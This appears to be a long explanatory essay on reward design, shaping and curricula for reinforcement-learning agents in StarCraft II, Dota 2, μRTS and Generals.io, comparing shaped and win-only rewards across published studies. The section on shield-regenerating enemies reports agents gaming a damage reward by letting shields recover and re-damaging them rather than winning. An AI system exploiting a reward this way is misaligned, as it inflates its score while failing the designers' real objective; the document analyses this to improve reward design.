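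StarCraft II's rules fix the order of many sub-goals, much as the first room of Montezuma's Revenge makes the player fetch a key before opening a door. A Terran player must build a supply depot before a barracks, and a barracks before training any marines, the basic Terran soldiers. But the rules don't determine how many of each to build or when to attack. Players call their chosen sequence a build order, and the best one depends on what the opponent is doing.

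In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, released software for training agents to play StarCraft II. The first learning agent tested on the full game never beat the easiest built-in opponent, according to *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022). Researchers have tested hand-made sub-goals on the software's mini-games, which are short exercises in a few skills.

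### Building marines in four stages

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) chose the two mini-games in which earlier agents had fallen furthest behind human experts. In Build Marines, the agent has 450 seconds to train as many marines as it can. In Collect Minerals and Gas, it has 900 seconds to gather both resources. Xu and colleagues used their knowledge of the game to divide each mini-game into stages.

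| Mini-game | Stages in order | Average reward needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Build Marines | Build supply depots; build barracks; train marines with the buildings already in place; play the full mini-game | 7, 7, 7, 2 |
| Collect Minerals and Gas | Play the full mini-game; build refineries; collect gas from finished refineries; do both; play the full mini-game again | 300, 5, 5, 5, 500 |

Each stage was a modified mini-game that started with the previous sub-goal complete and rewarded its own. For example, an agent learning to train marines began with a barracks and earned nothing for building another. The agent learned with PPO and kept its network from one stage to the next. It moved to the next stage when its average reward passed the threshold or when it had used that stage's share of the 10 million samples (recorded steps of play).

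The full version of Build Marines came last because it rewards only finished marines, and an untrained agent would almost never produce one. Collect Minerals and Gas rewards mining from the start, so its full version could come first. It came back at the end so that the agent would combine its skills and not forget how to mine.

| | Build Marines: average score | Build Marines: samples | Minerals and Gas: average score | Minerals and Gas: samples |
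|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained in stages | 6.7 | 3.4 million | 478.5 | 10 million |
| 2017 baseline | 3 | 600 million | 3,978 | 600 million |
| Stronger agent from 2019 | 123 | 10 billion | 5,055 | 10 billion |
| Human expert | 133 | – | 7,566 | – |

In Build Marines, the agent's average score of 6.7 was more than twice the baseline's, with less than 1 percent of the samples. But that was the average of the best of five agents, and the worst averaged 0.1. The baseline's best single game was also better, with 42 marines against 22. Xu and colleagues did not train an agent on the plain reward with the same algorithm and number of samples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sub-goals.

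In Collect Minerals and Gas, the agent scored 12 percent of the baseline's average. Xu and colleagues suggest that Build Marines mainly requires the right steps in the right order, whereas gathering resources requires doing each step efficiently. The rewards for gathering were also in the thousands, while those for building refineries stayed below a hundred, which made learning uneven. The thresholds were another possible obstacle, because even a successful agent would have stopped training in the last stage once its average reached 500, about an eighth of the baseline's score.

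Splitting the game into stages did help Xu and colleagues see what had gone wrong. The worst Build Marines agent rarely built a barracks, except by chance. Their algorithm moves an agent on once a stage's share of the samples runs out, even if the agent has failed that stage, so this one could have reached the marine stages without being able to build the barracks that marines require.

### Practising on an easier task

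*Designing Curriculum for Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II* (Hao, Sweetser and Aitchison, Australian National University) compares sub-tasks with simpler ways of making practice easier, using two mini-games. In Defeat Roaches, nine marines fight groups of four roaches, and the agent earns reward for kills and loses reward for each marine that dies. In Collect Mineral Shards, two marines pick up as many shards as they can in two minutes.

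For Defeat Roaches, the sub-task was a new scenario in which nine marines attack a building that quickly repairs itself. If the marines stop firing, they lose their progress, so the agent has to learn to keep them all attacking one target. For Collect Mineral Shards, the sub-task was an existing mini-game in which one marine walks to a marked spot. Other agents practised with fewer units, on smaller maps, or in versions where weaker roaches or more shards made rewards easier to get.

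| Practice before the full mini-game | Defeat Roaches: final score | Defeat Roaches: episodes until stable | Mineral Shards: final score | Mineral Shards: episodes until stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60,000 | 85 | 40,000 |
| Fewer units | 60 | 100,000 | 85 | 50,000 |
| Easier rewards | 70 | 70,000 | 65 | 60,000 |
| Smaller maps | 100 | 120,000 | 85 | 50,000 |
| Sub-task | 110 | 120,000 | 100 | 35,000 |

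Agents that practised a sub-task had the highest final score in both games. These figures show faster learning only in Mineral Shards, although Hao and colleagues conclude that sub-tasks consistently sped up learning. In Defeat Roaches, the agent that practised took twice as long to reach a stable score as the agent that didn't, but its score was much higher. Hao and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each agent, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

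Without practice, the agent moved its marines to a corner and let them fire at whichever roach was nearest. The agent that had practised on the building and the one that had practised on small maps, where the marines had no room to avoid a direct fight, both learned to concentrate their fire on one roach at a time. The small-map agent scored 100 without a sub-task designed to teach this tactic, so most of the improvement did not depend on the designers knowing it.

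Making rewards easier to get could also make practice less useful. After practicing with more crystals on the map, the agent scored 65, compared with 85 without practice. Hao and colleagues suspect that random movement earned so much reward that the agent was slow to connect the reward with walking to a crystal.

### From counting buildings to counting wins

Liu and colleagues trained agents for the full game on a single machine by limiting what the agents had to learn. Their agent played Protoss against a built-in Terran opponent on a small map, using only two basic types of soldier, Zealots and Stalkers. Every eight seconds, a controller network chose between a network that ran the base and one that directed the army. The chosen network then acted once a second.

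The agent used macro-actions, short sequences such as selecting a worker and ordering it to build something. Liu and colleagues extracted common sequences from 30 expert games, which reduced the number of possible actions from hundreds to dozens. Even an agent that chose macro-actions at random won 3 percent of games against level 7, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, while random play without them never won.

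The same experts' games supplied the first reward. They ended with an average of 16 workers, an army of 40 and 17 buildings of four kinds. The agent earned 1 for each new unit or building while it had fewer of that kind than the experts, and lost 1 for each new one after that. At the end of the game it also received

50 × outcome − 10 × minutes played,

where the outcome is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

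The time penalty can make a slow win score lower than a quick loss. A loss after three minutes gives −50 − 30 = −80, while a win after fourteen gives 50 − 140 = −90. The rewards for units and buildings could make up the difference, but the agent still had a strong incentive to finish quickly. It learned to attack early with Zealots, although Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limited choice of soldiers.

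Against easy opponents, this reward worked about as well as one based only on winning or losing, but it worked much better against level 7 opponents. The game's own score was a poor substitute for either, because an agent trained on it sometimes kept raising its score when it could have attacked and won. By training first against easier opponents, the best agent with the designed reward won 93 percent of its games at level 7.

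Opponents at levels 8 to 10 cheat by seeing more of the map, getting extra resources, or both. To play against them, Liu and colleagues added a third layer of networks, trained from scratch and rewarded only for the game's outcome. They later rearranged the layers and improved the training settings.

| Agent | Win rate at level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, designed reward, trained at level 7 | 74% | 71% | 43% |
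| Three layers, win or loss only | 79% | 87% | 86% |
| Revised three layers, win or loss only | 96% | 97% | 94% |

Liu and colleagues found that the third layer and the win-or-loss reward worked better together than either did alone. But they changed several things at once and did not test the designed reward in the final system, so the gain from 43 to 94 percent at level 10 does not measure the effect of the reward.

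The sparse reward may have worked in the final system partly because the agent played 1,000 games before each update, compared with 100 in the original setup. If the agent wins 1 percent of its games early in training, it learns from about ten wins per update instead of one. The macro-actions also make those early wins more likely.

Without the designed reward, the agent was no longer pushed to copy the experts' numbers. The base network also no longer had a separate target it could meet while losing the game, a problem that recursive optimality permits. But the designers' knowledge still limited the agent's play through the hierarchy, the macro-actions and the choice of soldiers.

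### AlphaStar and human build orders

Designers can also use rewards to choose an agent's style of play. When Liu and colleagues added 5 points for every Stalker, their agent learned to assemble a large group before attacking. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, used rewards for a wide range of styles taken from human games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

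They give an example of why self-play may not find a new strategy among so many choices. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages it from building more. To learn that aircraft are worthwhile, the agent would have to build and use them skilfully over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

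AlphaStar therefore began by learning to predict the actions of human players in recorded games. Some of this training also gave it a statistic z, which summarises the strategy in a human game, such as its build order. The agent's policy can be written as

π(a | s, z),

the probability of action a given everything observed so far, s, and the strategy z.

AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. In some games it received a z describing the strategy from a human game, and earned extra reward for following it, on top of the reward for winning. According to Liu and colleagues, the extra reward had separate parts for the build order, the units built, the upgrades and the effects used. In other games AlphaStar received no z and could choose its own strategy. Throughout training, it also received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those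 it had learned from human games.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human data contributed, using a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games and a smaller league. The table shows each agent's Elo against a fixed set of test agents. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, the easiest built-in opponent 418 and the built-in "Elite" opponent 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
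|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation, and a penalty for departing from human play added another 380. One likely reason is that an agent without the penalty quickly forgets human strategies it isn't using. Adding z brought a further 140 points, which gives an expected score of about 69 percent against the agent without z. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewarding the agent for following a strategy from the effect of telling it which strategy to play.

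The reward mainly helps by adding variety. It keeps the agent practising strategies that it might otherwise abandon after a few losses, and its opponents in the league have to learn to beat them. When AlphaStar played people online, Vinyals and colleagues used the version without z, which did not have to follow an assigned strategy. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest human league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

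But the same reward may discourage useful changes of plan. If the opponent launches an early attack, the best response may be to abandon the build order and train defenders, but the agent then loses some of its reward for following z. The games without an assigned strategy reduce this problem, but the penalty for departing from human play still applies to them and discourages the agent from trying strategies that people rarely use.

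Liu and colleagues argue that AlphaStar found no tactics beyond those that human players already knew. If so, it differed from AlphaGo Zero, which found new sequences of moves without learning from human games. But Go is a very different game. The StarCraft II experiment also doesn't show that learning without human data must fail, because the agent trained that way had limited training in a simplified league and might have improved with more.

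Liu and colleagues also built a much smaller version of AlphaStar that could train on one machine. When it started from random play, it hardly ever received a useful signal, because most of the actions it chose were impossible at that moment. When it started from imitating human games, it won 74 percent of games against the easiest opponent after three days of training, but none against the level 7 opponent. Their hierarchical agent won 93 percent at level 7 with similar computing resources, so macro-actions were a more effective way to use human games at this scale.

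### Enemies whose shields grow back

Combat offers a simpler measure of progress than a build order does, because a team has to damage its enemies to destroy them. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Samvelyan and colleagues, is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The aim is to win as often as possible, but the standard reward also pays for damage and kills. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

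R = damage dealt + 10 × enemies killed + 200 if the team wins.

The challenge also offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from such a reward as prohibitively hard in most of the battles. Samvelyan and colleagues encouraged researchers to use the standard reward to keep their results comparable. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats rewards for damage as the conventional setting.

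The reward originally counted damage to both an enemy's health and its shield, and Protoss shields recover over time. Dharna and colleagues report Samvelyan's account that the agents repeatedly let a Protoss enemy's shield recover and then damaged it again for more reward, instead of finishing the enemy off.

The designers assumed, apparently without noticing, that damage is permanent. If it were, the total reward for damage could never exceed the enemies' combined health and shields, and earning more would always bring the team closer to winning. But shields recover, so agents can earn the reward for damaging them repeatedly, like the bonus in the corridor. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) describes scaling the rewards so that no episode can earn more than 20, but that limit also holds only if damage is permanent.

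An example shows why a bonus of 200 for winning doesn't necessarily prevent the exploit. Suppose the last enemy has lost its shield and has 80 health points left. Destroying it now earns 80 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, or 290 in total. If the team waits for a shield of 80 points to recover and removes it again, it gains another 80 and can still collect the 290 afterwards. With a delay of k steps and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting earns more when

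0.99ᵏ × (80 + 290) > 290,

which is true for any delay of up to 24 steps. The same calculation applies after every cycle, so the team would keep postponing the win until something forced it to stop. A larger bonus for winning would shorten the delay that the team is willing to accept, but the right size would depend on how fast shields recover.

The designers could instead subtract reward when a shield recovers. If the potential were the negative of the enemies' remaining health and shields, the team would lose 80 points of reward when 80 shield points recovered and regain 80 by removing them, apart from discounting. Rewarding only kills would also stop agents from collecting reward by repeatedly damaging a recovering shield, since a dead enemy doesn't return, but it would give them less guidance.

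In Hao and colleagues' practice task, a target that repaired itself had the opposite effect. The agent earned reward only for destroying the building, so letting it recover wasted the damage already done. Targets in Samvelyan and colleagues' battles recovered in much the same way, but the agents had already been rewarded for damaging them.

The designers fixed the shield exploit after they saw it. It was easy to spot by watching the battles, but it would have looked like progress to someone who checked only the training reward. The win rate is a better check, but it might not reveal the problem if the agents delayed every victory and still won in time.

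### Action guidance

A designer can use a shaping reward to help an agent learn without training the final agent to maximize that reward. In *Action Guidance* (2020), Huang and Ontañón trained a main agent only on the sparse reward, while a helper agent learned from a shaping reward and initially chose most of the actions. They tested the method in μRTS, a real-time strategy game that is much simpler than StarCraft II but also involves gathering resources, constructing buildings and fighting.

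At each step, the helper chooses the action with probability ε and the main agent chooses it with probability 1 − ε. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep ε at 95 percent for an initial period, such as 800,000 steps, so that most of the play comes from the helper.
2. After each episode, update both agents from the same play, the helper with the shaping reward and the main agent with the sparse reward.
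3. Reduce ε steadily to zero over a second period, such as 1 million steps, until the main agent makes every choice.

The main agent has to learn from actions that it usually didn't choose. To correct for this, the algorithm uses the ratio

ρ = π_main(a | s) / π_acting(a | s),

which compares how likely the main agent was to choose the action with how likely the acting agent was. If the main agent had a 10 percent chance of choosing it and the helper a 50 percent chance, the ratio is 0.2. Multiplying these ratios over a whole episode makes learning very unstable, so Huang and Ontañón use the ratio for each step separately and limit its effect on an update, as PPO does.

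They also found that the main agent sometimes settled on a useless policy early in training, probably because it had learned from too many episodes without reward. They therefore tested a version that skipped an agent's update whenever an episode had no reward for that agent.

The hardest of the three tasks was to win a full game against an opponent that acted at random. The main agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, while the helper's reward was far more detailed.

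| Event | Helper's reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Producing a combat unit | 7 |
| Producing a worker or harvesting a resource | 1 |
| Making a valid attack | 1 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 |
| Moving closer to the enemy base | 0.2 per unit of distance |

A single combat unit earned more reward than winning, so an agent trained on this reward could gain more by prolonging the game. In some runs, agents trained only on the shaping reward learned to attack early with their workers, while in others they learned to concentrate on harvesting and producing units. With action guidance and a long second period, the main agent almost always learned the early attack, which Huang and Ontañón consider an efficient way to beat a random opponent.

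In another task, the sparse reward was +1 for each combat unit produced. The shaping reward gave +1 for each harvest or building and +7 for each combat unit. An agent trained on the shaping reward gathered all the resources before it started producing units, while an agent trained with action guidance did both at once. The two earned similar amounts of shaping reward, but the second would be much better prepared for an early attack.

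Action guidance depends on a helper that sometimes achieves the true objective. If the shaping reward leads the helper to keep harvesting and never win, the main agent has no wins to learn from. The helper may also steer the main agent towards one way of winning before the main agent has tried others. Unlike potential-based shaping, though, the method allows almost any shaping reward without changing the main agent's objective.

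*Action Guidance* proposes the method as a possible alternative to AlphaStar's training on human games. Beating a random opponent is weak evidence that it could be one, because such an opponent cannot defend against an early attack or punish an agent for neglecting its economy. Huang and Ontañón left tests against stronger opponents for future work.

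## Dota 2 and Generals.io: hand-designed rewards against win or loss alone

Liu and colleagues' StarCraft II agent did well when rewarded only for winning, but only after macro-actions had made the game much smaller. Dota 2 and Generals.io allow a more direct test because, in both games, researchers trained strong agents through self-play and compared a hand-designed reward with one based only on the result.

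In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three paths, or lanes. A match lasts about 45 minutes, in which an agent makes about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five, a team run by five copies of one network, trained for ten months and beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes.

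### What OpenAI Five earned reward for

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say they used their own knowledge of the game to write the reward at the start of the project and changed it little afterwards. These are the main parts of the reward.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
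| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero who gains them |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Spending a second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

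Killing an enemy hero brings a lot of gold and experience. The designers thought the total reward for a kill was too high, so they added a penalty of 0.6.

The reward for health contains a more detailed piece of advice. If x is the fraction of health a hero has left, that health is worth

2 × (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2.

Losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by about 0.56 and losing the second half lowers it by about 1.44, so the agent has more reason to protect a hero who is nearly dead.

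Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say its guarantee doesn't apply. The health reward comes close to the required form, since a hero loses reward when injured and regains it by healing. The gold reward does not, because a hero keeps the reward after spending or losing the gold.

Destroying one barracks also earns more than winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which uses a similar reward for a simpler strategy game, notes that agents trained this way can earn more from other good behaviour than from winning. Its designers did not correct this with a much larger reward for winning because, in their informal experience, very large rewards can make learning worse.

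### Opponents, time and teammates

In self-play both teams use much the same policy, so a reward for gold could lead them to leave each other alone and collect as much as possible. OpenAI (2018) prevented this by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides gains 1,000 gold, each one earns a reward of 6 and has the enemy average of 6 subtracted, leaving zero. A team has to do better than its opponents to earn anything, although a team with a big lead might still earn more by extending it than by ending the match.

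Heroes become far more powerful during a match, so most of the gold and kills come late. To keep the agent from neglecting the opening, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes played. Destroying a barracks earns 3.6 after 10 minutes but only about 0.8 after 40, while winning always earns 5. By the end of a long match, winning is therefore worth much more than any building.

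At the start of a match, however, discounting makes the reward for winning almost negligible. For part of the training, the discount factor set a time horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward lost about 63 percent of its value with every 180 seconds of delay. A win 45 minutes away counted for less than a millionth of its full value, so in the opening the agent learned almost entirely from the other rewards. The team later extended the horizon to 840 seconds, which raised the value of the same win to about 4 percent.

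Berner and colleagues also had to decide how far heroes should share rewards. They used a number τ between 0 and 1, which they called team spirit. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 3 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.6. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 2.28 and each teammate 0.18. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. The team's total is 3 in both cases, but with a low τ each hero can more easily learn which of its own actions earned reward.

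OpenAI Five began training with τ at 0.3 and ended at 1. In a separate test of early training, fully individual rewards worked best for the weakest agents, but τ = 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expect full sharing to be best for strong agents, because the team wins or loses together, but they did not test this.

The timing of this shift may have mattered. In a second training run, called Rerun, agents got worse once they began using the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and anyone can pick up. In the original run, the designers had introduced the item only after τ reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made the rewards in Rerun too variable to learn from.

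### Making agents try what they would avoid

At one stage of training, all five heroes moved along a single lane as a group and fought whoever they met. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. In response, the designers assigned each hero randomly chosen lanes in each training game and penalized it 0.15 for every second spent elsewhere. The penalty for a minute in the wrong lane is about 9, nearly twice the reward for a win. The penalty stopped at a random point in the game, and the network could observe the assignment, so it could learn that the rule held only for that game.

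Berner and colleagues trained agents with and without lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may have been unnecessary. The finished system also moved its heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do. The designers had correctly identified a bad habit, but the agents could apparently have unlearned it without the penalty.

Roshan, a powerful creature that waits in a fixed place on the map, posed a different problem. Early agents that attacked it lost, so they learned to stay away and never discovered when they had become strong enough to win. The designers therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in each training game. Without any new reward, weak agents could then kill it in some games and learn that doing so was worthwhile.

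The designers also varied the heroes' starting strength, the items they bought and the line-ups, and had the agent play a fifth of its games against earlier versions of itself. OpenAI had learned the value of variety from its first one-against-one agent, which beat other programs but played poorly against people. It started to beat people after the designers began to vary properties such as health and speed during training.

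The designers supplied some of their knowledge through hand-written rules rather than through the reward. These rules chose which items to buy and which abilities to improve, so people would still have decided part of the strategy even if the reward had depended only on winning.

### OpenAI's tests of a plain reward

OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 agent, presented in August 2017, learned from a shaped reward that included rewards for kills and for landing the final blow on creeps. Irpan (2017) guessed at the time that the reward was shaped, writing in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that training on wins and losses alone "would be insane". OpenAI then tried rewarding only wins and losses, which worked better than he had expected.

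The agent trained on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and improved less steadily, but it reached the level of semi-professional players. It scored 70 on TrueSkill, a rating scale similar to Elo, while OpenAI's best one-against-one agent scored 90. This was a single experiment, and the best agent may have had other advantages, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

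Berner and colleagues later repeated the test with teams of five, again on a small scale. The team trained on wins and losses reached a rating of 155, while a program that followed hand-written rules was rated about 100. On this scale, a team rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80 percent of the time. The team trained on wins and losses played the opening less well than one trained on the full reward, but it learned to coordinate its fights late in the match, when its actions were closest to the result.

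This comparison also changed the discounting. The team trained only on wins and losses had a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds, so a win 45 minutes away kept nearly half its value. The change was necessary because the shorter horizon would have discounted the only reward to almost nothing in the opening. A designer who removes shaping rewards may therefore have to change other settings to make a comparison fair.

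Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training. Their experiments suggest that the rewards mainly made training faster, which at this scale could determine whether a project is possible. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, and at a tenth of the speed it would have taken almost five years.

More training also made at least one special reward unnecessary. Good players stand in front of their own creeps to slow them down, a trick known as creep blocking. OpenAI's one-against-one agent learned it from a reward written for that purpose. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned the trick without any such reward.

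The full reward could also hide progress. While fixing a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced an agent that beat the previous version about 55 percent of the time. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it optimized the shaped reward, which was about the same for both agents.

Rewards for winning or losing alone have done worse in other games. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for training agents, reports that standard algorithms could not learn to play well from a reward of +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it. These algorithms received a result after every round, as OpenAI's agents did after every match, so frequent results are not always enough. The amount of training and the choice of algorithm probably matter too.

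### Generals.io with a potential

Generals.io is a browser game simple enough for a university group to train agents for the full game. In the two-player version, each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and wins by capturing the other's general. Players see only the squares next to their own territory, but a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army.

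Each general produces one army unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each square a player owns gains one. A player can also use 40 to 50 units to capture a neutral castle, which then produces units at the same rate as a general. A castle that takes 45 units to capture needs 90 turns to replace them, and the player is open to attack in the meantime.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained their agent in two steps. It first learned to predict the moves in 16,320 games involving strong human players, then improved through self-play with PPO for 36 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI training. During self-play it received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a shaping reward based on the potential

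φ(s) = 0.3 φ_land(s) + 0.3 φ_army(s) + 0.4 φ_castle(s).

Each part compares the two players' totals:

φₓ(s) = log(agent's total / enemy's total) / log(maximum ratio).

The maximum ratio is a constant that keeps each part between −1 and 1. Equal totals give 0, and because of the logarithm, having twice as much as the enemy and having half as much give values of equal size and opposite sign. The agent gains reward when its share of land, army or castles grows and loses reward when it shrinks.

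Straka and Schmid do not mention setting the potential to zero at the end of the game, as the guarantee requires. Without this step, and without discounting, a player who won from far behind could end with a total of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a player who lost from far ahead.

The agent trained with shaping won 71.9 percent of 2,000 games against one trained without it. Straka and Schmid report that without shaping, the agent soon settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it built up an advantage first and took fewer risks. If the guarantee held, the best policy was the same for both agents, and shaping changed only which policy the agent reached in the training time it had.

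The 71.9 percent win rate may overstate how much better the shaped agent was in general. Against the original agent trained to imitate human play, the agent without shaping won 68.8 percent of games and the agent with shaping won 73.6 percent. The shaped agent's advantage was about 160 Elo points in direct games but only about 40 when measured against this third opponent. Part of its advantage in direct games may therefore have come from handling the unshaped agent's reckless attacks.

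Straka and Schmid then trained the agent against several of its earlier versions at once. The resulting agent, zero v3, won 54.8 percent of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest earlier program, and ranked among the top 25 players on the public two-player ladder.

### First place without shaping

A year later, the same researchers and a colleague stopped using human games and reward shaping. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), the agent starts from random play, and its only rewards are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

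The new agent played on the public ladder for two months from April 2026 and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. It also beat zero v3 by 22 games to 1, and Straka and colleagues attribute the one loss to a failed connection.

The two agents differ in almost every respect, not just in their rewards, so the score of 22 to 1 doesn't show that the plain reward is better.

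| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss |
| Start of training | Imitation of human games | Random play with the bases close together |
| Opponents in self-play | Its three most recent predecessors | Itself |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Self-play training | 36 hours on one H100 | 7 days on four H200s |

The later agent used 672 hours of processor time, almost 19 times as much as the earlier agent, and its processors were newer. A rewritten simulator also ran many times faster than the old one. The agent that played on the ladder used an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. For most of the training, this averaged network was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version.

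The second technique trained the network only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from its predictions, which reduced the computation needed for each round of training. In a separate test, after 24 hours, agents that learned from only some of their moves in this way were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents that learned from every move. A change unrelated to the reward can therefore help at least as much as shaping did in the experiment described next.

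### A lead of 150 points, then 90

Straka and colleagues also compared the two rewards directly. They trained eight agents with the same network and settings, four with shaping and four without, on one H200 each. All eight played on boards of 18 by 18 squares. The potential for this experiment was

Φ(s) = 0.3 · log(a/a′)/log 1.6 + 0.3 · log(l/l′)/log 1.3,

where a and l are the agent's army and land, and a′ and l′ are the enemy's. The program limited each fraction to the range from −1 to 1 and set the potential to zero at the end of the game, so the guarantee applied.

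This potential leaves out castles, which had the largest weight in the 2025 version. Suppose both players have 150 units and the agent spends 45 on a castle. Its army falls to 70 percent of the enemy's, and the potential falls by about 0.23. The castle later produces new units, which restore the lost reward, but a beginner is at first penalized for a sound investment. The 2025 potential would have reduced this penalty by rewarding the castle itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well that version would have done.

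The shaped agents were slightly behind at first. After 24 hours they led by an average of 150 Elo points and won 75 percent of head-to-head games. After 48 hours their lead had fallen to about 90 points and their win rate to 65 percent.

The leads behind this average varied widely. Straka and colleagues paired each shaped agent with the unshaped agent that had the same random seed. After 48 hours, the leads in the four pairs were 2, −1, 152 and 219 points. Shaping no longer made much difference in two pairs, but in another the lead was larger than the average had been a day earlier. With only four pairs, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to well above 150.

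Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the advantage would shrink further with more training. This is reasonable because both rewards have the same best policy, so the gap would disappear if both groups of agents kept improving until they found it. But having the same best policy doesn't guarantee that either group would find it, or determine how long that would take.

Two averages are also too few to establish a trend. Each agent in the experiment trained on about 2.6 billion turns of play, compared with about 40 billion for the agent that played on the ladder. If the lead fell by 40 percent with every doubling of training, it would be about 12 points at 40 billion turns. But it could stay near 90 if the unshaped agents in the two slower pairs had settled on a weaker style.

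Training a shaped agent at full scale would settle the question. It would take about as much compute as one of the three full-scale runs that Straka and colleagues used to compare learning-rate schedules. The results so far support only the narrower conclusion that shaping helps a Generals.io agent that has had little training, but that an agent can become stronger than any human player without it if trained for long enough.

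The 22–1 score is consistent with this conclusion but adds little support. It corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points for the agent without shaping, whereas in the controlled experiment the agent with shaping led by about 100 points. Computing power, the new network and the other changes must have more than offset the disadvantage of training without shaping.

### From the reward to the starting positions

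The 2026 agent did not learn the full game from wins and losses alone. In a normal game the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general. Straka and colleagues found that training from these starting positions was ineffective because the agent rarely received a reward.

They therefore used a curriculum. In the first stage the generals were 2 to 6 steps apart, so that even random moves often won the game. Later stages placed them 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17 and finally 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 percent of 512 test games against an opponent that played at random.

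The 2025 agent didn't need this help because it had already learned from human games how to find and capture a general. Neither agent relied on the shaping reward to get its first wins. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents learned without a similar curriculum, possibly because creeps attack the enemy base whatever the heroes do, so even a match between beginners can end in a win.

The curriculum requires less knowledge of strategy than the potential does, because its designer only has to know that a nearby general is easier to capture. The designer of the potential has to believe that land, army and castles lead to victory and decide how much each is worth. The curriculum never changes the reward, and its last stage uses normal distances, so a habit from the early stages that loses full games should eventually disappear. An agent could still keep a tendency to attack early, which works well when the generals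 are close.

All eight agents in the experiment used the curriculum, so the experiment did not test whether shaping could replace it. A potential based on land gives an untrained agent feedback from its first few moves, even in a game that nobody wins. But the shaped agents started slowly, which suggests that shaping adds little while wins are easy to get.

The designers' knowledge also remained in the network's inputs, which included the enemy's total army and land over the last 512 turns and a record of the castles and generals the network had seen. Army and land had also made up the potential. The designers still selected these quantities as useful information for the agent, but no longer set how much each was worth.

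### Stronger learners and faulty rewards

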